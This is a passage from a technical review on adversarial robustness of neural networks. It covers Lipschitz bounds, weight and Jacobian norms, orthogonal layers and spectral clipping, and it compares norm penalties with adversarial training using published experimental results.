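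Exact rescaling can amplify differences without limit, even in a single layer. For example, a column of length 0.0001 and its negative are 0.0002 apart before rescaling to length 1, and 2 apart afterwards. Practical implementations include a small constant that limits the amplification in each layer, but these limits multiply across layers.

The theorem does not directly apply to a deployed classifier with fixed normalisation statistics. A perturbation cannot change the numbers that such a network divides by, so the product bound with the |γ|/σ factors holds. The worst cases also seem to be rare. In an experiment with two-column matrices, the constructed pairs separated exponentially with depth, but the median and 95th-percentile separation of random nearby pairs barely changed.

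Soleymani and Daneshmand then looked for signs of the mechanism in trained networks. Most images are close to low-rank matrices, so the theory predicts that noise that adds new directions does more damage than noise that only changes the image's existing singular values. They compared several kinds of equal-energy noise on a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, and on small networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. All the networks used batch normalisation.

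Noise in the singular values generally did the least damage, while independent noise in every pixel reduced accuracy, confidence and margins much more. On the two simpler datasets, networks with batch normalisation often stayed accurate at low noise levels but lost accuracy more abruptly as the noise increased than matched networks without it.

Shifting whole rows or columns of pixels also did more damage than changing the singular values. These shifts often left the measured rank unchanged or lowered it, so an increase in rank cannot be the whole explanation. The noise was random, so the experiments do not measure robustness to attacks.

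### Networks that make the bound tight

In networks without normalisation, weight norms can give useful guarantees if the designer makes every layer preserve lengths. All the singular values of an orthogonal matrix are 1, so it stretches every direction equally and misalignment between layers cannot arise. The product of several orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, combine orthogonal matrices with an activation that takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. Its slopes are all 1 or −1, so it never removes part of a perturbation as an inactive ReLU does. Hu and colleagues also prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without a change of sign. They therefore use shifts instead of convolutions to combine information from neighbouring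 pixels. The Jacobian of the stacked blocks is orthogonal at almost every input, so small perturbations keep their size.

Brau and colleagues explain that penalising a weight matrix's distance from orthogonality leaves it only approximately orthogonal, which gives no strict limit on the Lipschitz constant. Stricter methods compute each matrix from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always gives a norm of at most 1. *LipNeXt* instead uses an optimiser whose steps keep the weight matrices orthogonal, with regular corrections for rounding and approximation errors.

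A Lipschitz constant of 1 is not enough to make a network robust. If training ignores the margin, the certified radii can be valid but close to zero. The training loss therefore typically rewards a margin of at least √2 times the desired radius. Hu and colleagues note that some designs allow singular values below 1, but their layers become nearly orthogonal after this kind of training. Training thus pushes the singular values up towards 1, and the robustness comes from the margin the network achieves within that limit.

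The usual measure of success is certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least ε. Unlike accuracy under an attack, it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. The table gives *LipNeXt*'s January 2026 results as percentages at three ℓ2 radii. Some of the networks also trained on images from a generative model.

| Dataset | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
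|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | no | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate network with 2 billion parameters for a radius of 1 on ImageNet. It reached a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network, but its clean accuracy was only 41.0%. More parameters did not always help. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, a version with 64 million parameters had a certified accuracy of 45.9% at the largest radius, compared with 43.3% for the version with 256 million. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to robust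 overfitting.

According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing are the leading certified methods for ℓ2 perturbations. Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input, so its guarantees hold only with high probability.

The ℓ2 guarantees cover only small ℓ∞ attacks. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to about 2/255, a quarter of the common budget of 8/255.

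Standard transformers have no global product bound because their attention layers are not Lipschitz. Attention replaces each token, or piece of the input, with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the averaging weights depend on products of the tokens. Suppose the tokens are the numbers 0, t and −t, and all the layer's weight matrices are set to 1. A small change to the first token is then multiplied by (1 + 2t²)/3 in that token's output. This factor is 67 for t = 10 and grows without limit as t increases.

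The spectral norms that Yan and colleagues tracked in vision transformers therefore do not bound those networks' global sensitivity. Some replacements for standard attention have a finite Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

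## Do adversarially trained networks have smaller weight norms?

Adversarial training does not consistently shrink a network's weight norms. In one early study, the singular values of a weight matrix shrank, but later comparisons found norms similar to or larger than those of ordinarily trained networks. Two other studies measured the relative sizes or the spread of a matrix's singular values, neither of which shows whether the largest one fell.

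### How to compute a convolution's norm

Most of these measurements come from convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across an image. Apart from adding a bias, the layer multiplies the whole image, written as a vector, by a large matrix M, and the layer's norm is the norm of M. Each row of M contains the kernel weights for one output channel at one position, with zeros elsewhere.

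A common shortcut is to reshape the kernel into a much smaller matrix, with one row for each output channel and one column for each weight that feeds into it. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, used this matrix for their spectral norm penalty. But as Liang and Huang note, the matrix's norm is not the norm of the convolution. Two kernels with three weights each, acting on a one-dimensional signal with wrap-around edges, show the difference.

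| Kernel | Spectral norm of the reshaped kernel | Spectral norm of the convolution |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.73 | 3 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The first kernel adds three neighbouring values, so it triples a constant signal. The second only doubles the signal and shifts it. Ranking the two layers by the norms of their reshaped kernels puts them in the wrong order.

For a typical 3 by 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, the norm of M is between one and three times the norm of the reshaped matrix. It cannot be smaller, because the reshaped matrix computes the output at a single position and is therefore a part of M. It is at most √9 = 3 times the reshaped norm, because each pixel contributes to at most nine output positions. If training reduces the reshaped norm by less than a factor of three, the norm of M may still have risen.

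Liang and Huang derived exact formulas for two other norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest ℓ1 norm of any row of M, and a full row contains every weight that feeds into one output channel. So

‖M‖∞ = max over output channels of the sum of |weight| over all input channels and kernel positions.

This holds for any stride and for zero padding, as long as at least one kernel position lies entirely inside the image. The ℓ1 norm uses columns instead, so it depends on which kernel weights multiply the same pixel. With a stride of 2, for example, the first and third weights of the kernel (1, 1, 1) multiply one pixel and the middle weight multiplies another, so the ℓ1 norm is 2, not 3.

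Evaluating these formulas 100 times took less than 0.03 seconds for each of six kernels, compared with 26 to 255 seconds for computing the spectral norm by the power method.

The spectral norm has no formula this simple. With a stride of 1 and wrap-around edges, a Fourier transform splits M into one small matrix per spatial frequency, and the layer's spectral norm is the largest singular value among these matrices. The power method also works for other strides and doesn't require storing M. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) provides an efficient way to normalise the spectral norm for any stride and padding.

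The ℓ∞ norm and the spectral norm can also change in opposite directions. In a 3 by 3 convolution with 64 input channels, each row of M has up to 576 nonzero entries, so the ℓ∞ norm can be up to √576 = 24 times the spectral norm. In practice, the norms seem to change together. When Liang and Huang held the layers' spectral norms constant during training, the ℓ1 norms barely changed.

### Did the norms shrink?

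Yoshida and Miyato trained a 40-layer DenseNet, a convolutional network with many connections between layers, on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. Their adversarial training gave equal weight to clean and attacked images. The attack took a single gradient step of ℓ2 length 1 on contrast-normalised images.

After ordinary training, the spectrum of a weight matrix was highly skewed, with a few singular values much larger than the rest. Adversarial training shrank the spectrum but kept the skew, as did ordinary training with weight decay. The adversarial objective contained no weight decay, so an explicit penalty does not explain the shrinkage. Only one matrix was plotted, chosen arbitrarily because all the matrices had similar spectra.

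This is the most direct support for the weight version of the claim, but it is limited. The spectrum was computed from a reshaped kernel, and Yoshida and Miyato measured accuracy on clean test images without reporting whether the network resisted attacks. Although weight decay and adversarial training changed the spectrum similarly, with small training batches weight decay raised clean test accuracy from 67.5% to 71.8%, while adversarial training left it at 67.5%.

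Liang and Huang made a broader comparison and found that adversarial training did not shrink the norms. They trained four convolutional networks (VGG-11, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF) on CIFAR-10 with three adversarial methods (standard adversarial training with PGD, adversarial logit pairing and TRADES). They computed the true ℓ∞ norm of every layer, the relevant norm for an ℓ∞ attack.

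The adversarially trained networks had layer norms comparable to or larger than those of the ordinarily trained networks. After adversarial training, the ResNet and the SENet had especially large norms and much higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. Layer by layer, the adversarially trained RegNet and SENet had much larger norms than their ordinarily trained counterparts.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, also found larger weight norms after adversarial training than after standard training, even with a strong weight decay of 0.01. In their experiments, networks with larger weight norms had a larger gap between robust performance on training and test data. Their bound on this gap grows with the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, so increasing each layer's norm by 10% in a ten-layer network raises the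 bound 2.6-fold. On this evidence, large weight norms in an adversarially trained network may be a sign of overfitting to the attacked training images.

Adversarial training may still regularise the operator norm of the network's Jacobian, since Roth and colleagues found that it strongly dampens the Jacobian's singular values.

### Did the spectrum change shape?

Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured the effective rank and effective sparsity of weight matrices. The effective rank is the sum of a matrix's singular values divided by its Frobenius norm. Its minimum is 1, when only one singular value is nonzero, and it equals √r when r singular values are equal and the rest are zero. The effective sparsity is the sum of the absolute values of the entries divided by the Frobenius norm, so a lower value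 means a sparser matrix. Multiplying a matrix by 10 changes neither ratio, so neither measures the size of the weights.

They fine-tuned ordinarily trained networks on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.05, using either a single step or 20-step PGD. One network had five hidden layers of 20 units and classified MNIST digits. Both ratios fell in some of its weight matrices, most visibly in the first, which looked like noise before fine-tuning and had clear patterns afterwards. The other network was a small convolutional one trained on Fashion-MNIST. Its first two convolutional layers became substantially sparser, but the effective rank of the second fell only slightly.

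The adversarially trained networks were fine-tuned from the original ones, so they had also trained for longer. On MNIST, fine-tuning on PGD attacks raised clean test accuracy from 95.1% to 96.9%, so the original network may not have finished learning. If so, extra training of any kind could account for part of the change in its weights.

The convolutional measurements again use reshaped kernels. Langenberg and colleagues state that the reshaped kernel has the same effective rank as the full convolution when the patches do not overlap. But by their definition the two ranks differ by a factor of √m, where m is the number of patches, because the full matrix repeats each singular value m times. This factor is the same before and after training, so it does not affect the comparison. The relationship does not hold when patches overlap.

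In *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and Jia (2020) measured the standard deviation of each layer's singular values. They trained ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ten-step ℓ∞ PGD and compared perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 16/255. The networks had no batch normalisation, so the scale of their weights affected the output.

On CIFAR-10, the larger budget reduced the spread in 41 layers by an average of 0.116 and increased it in 14 layers by an average of 0.031, so the total decrease was about 11 times the total increase. Training with single-step attacks gave consistent results.

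The CIFAR-100 figures are less reliable. The spread fell by a total of 3.75 across 39 layers. For the other 16, Wen and colleagues report a total increase of 0.4372, identical to the CIFAR-10 figure, and an average increase of 0.1103. These are inconsistent, because 16 layers with that average would give a total of about 1.8. If the average is correct, the total increase was nearly half the total decrease.

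Wen and colleagues reason that a layer with a narrower spread of singular values stretches perturbations more evenly in all directions. But an even stretch can still be large. A layer whose singular values are all 10 has no spread and multiplies the size of every perturbation by 10. Wen and colleagues did not report the largest singular values or compare the spectra with those of an ordinarily trained network.

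### One spectrum, three changes

The next table starts from a matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, and changes them in three different ways.

| Change | Singular values | Largest | Standard deviation | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.22 | 1.71 |
| Shrinking | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.61 | 1.71 |
| Flattening | 5, 4, 4, 4 | 5 | 0.43 | 1.99 |
| Lowering the rank | 5, 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 2.06 | 1.18 |

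Yoshida and Miyato's result resembles the second row, where all the values fall by the same factor. The smaller spread that Wen and colleagues found fits both the second row, where the spectral norm halves, and the third, where it rises by a quarter. The lower effective rank in Langenberg and colleagues' networks fits the last row, where the spectral norm also rises, but it would fit equally well if every value in that row were ten times smaller.

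A low effective rank can even make a network vulnerable. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one of them with a strong penalty on the sum of its weight matrix's singular values. The penalised network's singular values were much more concentrated in a few directions, and an attack could exploit those directions. Langenberg and colleagues treat low rank and sparsity together as a cause of robustness, so the two papers draw different conclusions from similar spectra.

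### Other influences on the weights

The type of attack used in training can change the result. A network can learn to resist a single-step attack by making its gradient misleading near the training points, without becoming less sensitive to small input changes. Wen and colleagues note that such networks can have no defence against PGD. In the Fashion-MNIST network, PGD training lowered the second layer's effective rank more than single-step training did. Yoshida and Miyato used only a single-step attack, so their result may not carry over to stronger ones.

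Weight decay can produce some of the same patterns without adversarial training. *Parseval Networks* (2017) compares the singular values of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay. The singular values varied widely without weight decay, with nearly as many small values as large ones, whereas many were close to zero with it, especially in the later layers, which suggests a low rank. A comparison between adversarial and ordinary training therefore needs to use the same weight decay in both.

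The learning rate matters too, particularly in networks with batch normalisation. Rescaling the weights before a normalisation layer leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector and every plain gradient step makes the vector longer. For example, a step of length 1 turns a vector of length 10 into one of length √101, or about 10.05.

The gradient also shrinks in proportion as the weights grow, which slows the growth. Let η be the learning rate, λ the weight decay and G the gradient's size when the weights have length 1. If G stays constant, the length of the weight vector after many steps is proportional to

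- √(ηG) without weight decay, where it keeps growing slowly
- (η/λ)^¼ · √G with weight decay, where growth and decay eventually balance.

A learning rate ten times higher therefore makes the weight norm about 3.2 times larger without weight decay and 1.8 times larger with it. This could affect Liang and Huang's comparison, because they used an initial learning rate of 0.1 for adversarial training but 0.01 in their earlier experiments with ordinary training. If the ordinary networks in the comparison came from those experiments, the learning rate alone could have roughly tripled the norms of the adversarially trained ones.

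Even at the same learning rate, adversarial training could increase G, because attacks keep the loss high for longer. A larger G would raise the weight norms without making the network more sensitive. This effect is probably not the only influence, because DenseNets normally contain batch normalisation too, and Yoshida and Miyato still saw the singular values shrink.

A layer's shape also affects its norm. If the entries of an m by n matrix are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ, its spectral norm is about (√m + √n)σ. With σ = 0.05, this is 2.3 for a 512 by 512 matrix and 3.2 for a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, use this relationship to bound the Lipschitz constant of a whole network. They suggest that weight decay helps adversarial training by reducing σ.

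The formula describes a network better at the start of training than at the end, because trained weights are neither independent nor Gaussian. But it shows why norms should be compared between networks with identical architectures.

Huang and colleagues also measured how far PGD attacks moved the output of each block in adversarially trained wide residual networks. Narrowing the first third of the network made the blocks there less sensitive, but did not reduce the sensitivity of the whole network. A change in one group of layers is therefore weak evidence about the network's overall response.

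### Transformers and other recent measurements

Yan and colleagues compared the spectral norms of vision transformers adversarially trained with different optimisers, so their results do not show how adversarial training itself changes the norms. None of the comparisons with ordinary training above covers vision transformers or robust networks trained on large sets of generated images.

The closest recent work on language models is *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026). Continuous adversarial training perturbs the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token inside the model, by up to a fixed ℓ2 distance. This avoids searching for harmful prompts word by word, which takes a lot of computation.

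For a simplified linear transformer, Fu and Wang prove a bound on the error under attack that depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix. The bound is smallest when these values are neither too large nor too small, so they add a penalty on the variance of the singular values. Their measurements of real language models compare adversarial training with and without this penalty, so they also don't show how the weights differ from those of an ordinarily trained model.

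In this setting, the training objective can favour a larger weight norm because the perturbation is added after the embedding matrix, where larger embeddings and smaller weights in the next layer reduce its effect. Suppose the embedding and the next layer each multiply a number by 1. A perturbation of 0.1 between them shifts the output by 0.1. If the factors are 10 and 0.1 instead, the output without a perturbation is unchanged, but the same perturbation shifts it by only 0.01.

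## Does penalising norms directly give the same robust accuracy?

A penalty on a network's local sensitivity can recover most of the robust accuracy that adversarial training gives. On ImageNet, one such penalty recovered 92% of that accuracy under AutoAttack. Penalties on the weight matrices recover far less. In networks with batch normalisation, they usually change robust accuracy by a few percentage points, and strong penalties often lower it.

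### Four ways to train the same network

Roth and colleagues compared both kinds of penalty with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using a seven-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation and a much larger wide residual network, WRN-28-10. They trained the smaller network in four ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, a global norm penalty following Yoshida and Miyato, and a data-dependent penalty on the operator norm of the Jacobian at the training points.

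Training and testing both used ten-step PGD attacks, with budgets of 1.75 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. These were the smallest budgets at which almost every attack on the ordinarily trained network succeeded. The network received images standardised to unit variance, so the ℓ2 budget may not be comparable with those in other papers.

A fair comparison also has to control for clean accuracy, because a penalty can trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Roth and colleagues tried 14 strengths of each penalty, from 0.00001 to 30, and chose those that brought clean accuracy close to the adversarially trained network's.

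| Training | Clean accuracy, 7-layer network | Clean accuracy, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 83.6% | 91.8% |
| Data-dependent penalty, spectral norm | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.9% | – |
| Data-dependent penalty, ℓ∞ to ℓ2 norm | 83.0% | – |
| Global penalty, spectral norm | 81.5% | – |

They then plotted robust accuracy against the attack's budget. On both architectures, the networks with the data-dependent penalty were as robust as the adversarially trained ones, and both were much more robust than the ordinarily trained ones. The global penalty added little robustness and lowered clean accuracy by 12 percentage points. The pattern was the same for ℓ∞ attacks when the penalty used the matching operator norm, and similar on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

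They also trained networks from scratch on weighted mixtures of adversarial training and the data-dependent penalty. They could trade one off continuously against the other, which they took as further confirmation that the two are equivalent. This is weaker evidence than the robustness curves, since it might also be possible to trade off two different methods continuously if both work.

### The effect on the Jacobian

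Adversarial training and the data-dependent penalty also had similar effects inside the network. Roth and colleagues computed all the singular values of the last hidden layer's Jacobian at 200 test images and their attacked versions. Both methods made these values much smaller, while the global penalty left them almost as they were after ordinary training. This Jacobian omits the final weight matrix, which could amplify the changes again, but the robustness curves suggest that it did not.

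Attacks on the trained networks aligned strongly with the directions that the Jacobian stretches most, and less with directions that have smaller singular values. A network with random weights did not show this pattern. The equivalence theorem alone does not predict the alignment, because it assumes attacks that maximise the change in the logits, and these attacks maximised the cross-entropy. The alignment weakened with larger perturbation budgets, as expected when a network is not exactly linear.

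The theorem also assumes that every allowed perturbation stays in one linear region. Roth and colleagues tested how closely the networks met this assumption by comparing the last hidden layer's actual response to a perturbation with the Jacobian's prediction. For networks trained adversarially or with the data-dependent penalty, the prediction stayed accurate for perturbations up to about the size allowed in training, even in the direction of an attack. The ordinarily trained network was much less linear, and its Jacobian developed large singular values a short distance from the data.

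So the theorem's assumption is roughly right for the finished networks, but partly because training has flattened them. It is less accurate early in training, when the network still resembles an ordinary one.

Both methods also made small perturbations less likely to switch ReLUs on or off near test images. Neither had any effect at inputs drawn at random from the whole input space. This is consistent with the earlier finding that adversarial training does not reliably shrink weight norms, since smaller weight norms would limit the network's sensitivity everywhere.

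A further experiment tested the theorem's assumption of an infinitely large attack step. Robustness rose as the step size in adversarial training increased, then stayed nearly constant even for very large steps. Training therefore does not seem to depend much on how closely the attack follows the power method, provided its steps are large enough.

### How direct was the data-dependent penalty?

Roth and colleagues describe two ways to apply their penalty. One adds the squared spectral norm of the Jacobian itself. The other uses the power method to find v, the direction of greatest stretch at the clean input, and adds a multiple of

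‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖₂².

Within one linear region, the two versions of the penalty are the same up to a constant factor. Roth and colleagues found the second version, which evaluates the network at a perturbed input, slightly more stable numerically. They may have used it for their main results, because the settings they report for the penalty include perturbation budgets of 1.75 and 8/255, which only the second version needs. If so, the perturbed input was as far from the original as the attack was allowed to go.

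The two versions of the penalty can differ when the perturbations extend beyond a single linear region. The steep one-dimensional network from earlier outputs 0 up to x = 0.45, then rises to 1 at x = 0.55. Its slope at the training point 0 is zero, so the first version of the penalty is zero. With ε = 0.5, the second version compares f(0.5) = 0.5 with f(0) = 0, so it penalises the rise.

The second version ignores the label, as the objective in the theorem does, but it chooses the direction entirely from the Jacobian at the clean input. Its success is good evidence that reducing the worst-case change in the logits is enough to match adversarial training in these experiments. It is weaker evidence that reducing the Jacobian's norm at the training points themselves would be enough.

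### Attack strength and batch normalisation

Roth and colleagues report that their conclusions also held with more than ten attack steps, but they did not use AutoAttack, so two networks with the same measured accuracy could still differ under a stronger attack. PGD's most familiar failure occurs when very large logits make the gradient vanish. This is unlikely to explain the penalty's success, because penalising changes in the logits discourages large logits.

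Batch normalisation makes the global penalty's failure harder to interpret. A network can shrink the weights before a batch normalisation layer without changing its function, so a global penalty may have little effect on the function. But clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 81.5%, so this penalty did change the function, although it did not make the Jacobian smaller. Accuracy may have fallen because smaller weights before batch normalisation make each training step change the function more.

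Inaccurate power-method estimates don't explain this either. Yoshida and Miyato's recipe uses one round of the power method per training step, and using ten rounds made no significant difference. However, the recipe estimates the norms of reshaped kernels, not of the convolutions themselves.

### Penalties on the weights under AutoAttack

Liang and Huang tested weight penalties with a stronger attack and on more architectures. They trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, with singular value clipping, and with their own method, norm decay. Singular value clipping repeatedly reduces any singular value of a convolution that exceeds a chosen limit. Norm decay adds the average ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm of the layers to the loss.

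In the ℓ∞ version of norm decay, each step shrinks only one output channel per layer. A convolution's ℓ∞ norm depends only on the channel with the largest sum of absolute weights, so the gradient is +1 or −1 for that channel's weights and zero for all others. After the step, a different channel may have the largest sum. Liang and Huang average the gradient over recent steps to prevent abrupt changes.

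They tried four strengths of weight decay, four clipping limits and four strengths of each version of norm decay, 16 settings in all. The next table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. The last four columns show the strongest setting of each method.

| Network | No penalty | Best of 16 | Weight decay | Clipping at 0.5 | ℓ1 norm decay | ℓ∞ norm decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
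| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 62.5% | 56.3% | 48.8% | 56.5% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 43.2% | 28.2% | 35.2% | 24.5% | 20.0% |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 23.5% | 30.5% | 33.6% | 28.6% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8% | 34.3% | 23.7% | 27.7% | 29.2% | 23.2% |

The largest gain was 6.2 percentage points, from clipping ResNet-18's singular values at 1.5. Some of that gain may be due to chance, because it is the best of 16 results on the test set. At its strongest setting, every method made every network less robust than no penalty did, and on the RegNet all 16 settings had this effect.

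Robust accuracy fell even though clean accuracy barely changed or rose. Compared with training without a penalty, the strongest ℓ∞ norm decay cut ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 37.0% to 20.0% but its clean accuracy only from 93.2% to 93.0%. Strong weight decay raised its clean accuracy to 94.3%.

A budget of 1/255 is also very small. At 4/255 and 8/255, all the penalised networks had essentially zero robust accuracy, so these penalties cannot replace adversarial training at the budgets it normally targets.

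Liang and Huang suggest that limiting the weights leaves the network fewer ways to be insensitive near the data, so it gives up some of that insensitivity to stay accurate. Another possible explanation is that the batch normalisation layers grew to offset the penalty, as they did in the clipping experiments described below. The network's function could then have changed for reasons unrelated to its sensitivity, such as a larger effective learning rate. Liang and Huang's experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

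### Orthogonal weights

Parseval networks keep the weight matrices close to orthogonal during training. Liang and Huang note that the published results show only slight gains in robustness in most cases, and losses in some. According to Finlay and colleagues, the implementation ignores batch normalisation, as do two of the three other weight-norm methods they reviewed.

Finlay and colleagues also measured how loose the bound behind these methods can be. On their networks, the product of the layers' norms was at least 10¹² and reached 10²³. The largest Jacobian norm they observed on the CIFAR-10 test set was 13.7 for an undefended 34-layer ResNeXt. A penalty could therefore greatly reduce the product without changing the network's sensitivity near the data.

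Stricter designs use exactly orthogonal layers, which closes most of this gap. Liang and Huang ran AutoAttack on one published network with orthogonal convolutions and an activation that preserves gradient norms. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 8.4% and its clean accuracy was 72.2%. The best adversarially trained networks of the time reached 59.5% robust accuracy.

The test is harsh because the orthogonal layers control sensitivity in ℓ2, and an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74. That is about 12 times the smallest radius (36/255) in the certified results described earlier. Liang and Huang add that such networks change both the activation function and the weights, so either could account for any gain in robustness.

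### Clipping with and without batch normalisation

Some earlier clipping methods did not control the norms they were meant to control. According to *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* (2024), two of them compute a convolution's norm exactly only when the image wraps around at the edges, and make large errors with other padding. Others divide all the weights by the largest singular value. For a layer with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, division gives 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, whereas clipping at 1 gives 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, which preserves more of the layer's function.

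The paper's own method, FastClip, tracks the largest singular value during training and reduces only the part above the limit. It brought the convolutions' norms very close to the target of 1, which makes it a fairer test of weight norms than the earlier methods. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over several runs. The Carlini–Wagner attack in the last column uses gradients and balances the size of the perturbation against its success.

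| Network | Clean | 50-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not clipped, with batch normalisation | 94.8% | 22.2% | 13.9% |
| Convolutions clipped, with batch normalisation | 95.3% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Convolutions and batch normalisation clipped separately | 90.6% | 26.0% | 41.5% |
| Convolutions clipped, and combined norms limited | 94.6% | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Convolutions clipped, no batch normalisation | 92.1% | 41.4% | 56.3% |

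With batch normalisation in place, precise clipping raised accuracy under PGD by only 2.3 points. The batch normalisation layers partly undid the clipping. In a small network trained on MNIST, the norms of these layers grew as the clipping limit fell, and the combined norm of a convolution and its batch normalisation layer decreased only slightly. In the clipped ResNet-18, some of these combinations still had norms far above 1.

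Clipping batch normalisation separately from the convolution guarantees a bound but restricts the network more than necessary. Suppose a convolution multiplies two channels by 1 and 0.1, and batch normalisation then multiplies them by 1 and 10. The combined norm is 1, although the product of the two norms is 10. Dividing the batch normalisation scales by 10 clips their norm to 1, but also reduces both combined factors from 1 to 0.1. On ResNet-18, separate clipping lowered clean accuracy by almost 5 points.

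FastClip can instead limit the combined norm of a convolution and its batch normalisation layer. This preserved clean accuracy, but accuracy under PGD was still only 25.0%. The combined norms were approaching the target slowly, so a stricter version might do better. Clipping improved accuracy more under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which suggests that its apparent benefit depends on the attack.

Removing batch normalisation made the most difference. The table has no unclipped network without batch normalisation, so on its own it cannot show whether the gain came from the clipping or the removal. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) reports that robustness rose as the clipping limit fell in ResNet-18 networks without batch normalisation, which suggests that the norms themselves have an effect. As the limit fell, attacks designed for one of these networks also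 became more likely to fool another clipped to the same limit, so combining several clipped networks adds less protection.

The approach has practical limits. Without batch normalisation, the four earlier clipping methods reached clean accuracies between 20% and 89% on CIFAR-10. Deep Layer Aggregation, a more complex architecture, did not train at all without batch normalisation. When it was included, FastClip raised the network's accuracy under PGD only from 21.7% to 22.5%.

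The absolute figures are probably too high. The experiments that clipped batch normalisation or limited the combined norm used a PGD budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. If that is an ℓ∞ budget, an accuracy of 25% is hard to reconcile with Liang and Huang's finding that clipped networks of the same type had almost no accuracy at 4/255 under AutoAttack. The PGD attack was probably weaker than AutoAttack. The FastClip experiments also include no adversarially trained network for comparison, so they show that weight norms can affect robustness, but not that controlling them can replace adversarial training.

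### Penalising the slope of the loss

On three networks, Finlay and colleagues compared their Lipschitz penalty, which acts on the largest loss gradient in each batch, with one-step adversarial training and with a combination of the two. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1.

| Network | Ordinary | Lipschitz penalty | Adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllCNN | 61.9% | 70.7% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
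| ResNet-34 | 44.0% | 72.9% | 81.8% | 83.3% |
| ResNeXt-34 | 46.0% | 80.9% | 86.5% | 87.5% |

The penalty alone achieved between 42% and 86% of the gain from adversarial training, and clean accuracy changed by less than a percentage point in every case. Finlay and colleagues did not tune the penalty's strength or the perturbation budget used in training, which was an ℓ2 distance of only 0.01. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the penalised ResNeXt had almost no robust accuracy and the adversarially trained one had less than 2%, so the comparison is informative only for very small perturbations.

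The same experiments show that networks with nearly equal Jacobian norms can differ in robustness. On ResNet-34, the largest Jacobian norm on the test data (with ℓ2 input and ℓ∞ output) was 11.7 after ordinary training, 3.1 with the penalty and 2.9 with adversarial training. Adversarial training was still 9 points more accurate under attack than the penalty. The maximum over a whole test set may come from a few unusual images, and robustness also depends on the margin.

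The effect of scale is clearer in another variant, in which Finlay and colleagues standardised the logits and limited their size with a tanh function. With the Lipschitz penalty, this reduced ResNet-34's largest Jacobian norm to 1.0, about a third of the adversarially trained network's, but accuracy under attack was only 71.3%. Shrinking the logits reduces the margin as well as the Jacobian.

Without any penalty or adversarial training, the tanh function raised the ResNeXt's accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 from 0% to 27%, but some of this gain may not be real robustness. Tanh never changes the order of the scores it receives, so it can't correct a decision, although it can change what the network learns. It is also almost flat for large inputs, which can leave a gradient-based attack without a useful gradient. Finlay and colleagues ran a gradient-free test on only 1,000 images per network,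 and the results they reported are for the strongest attack, PGD, which relies on gradients.

### Input-gradient penalties on ImageNet

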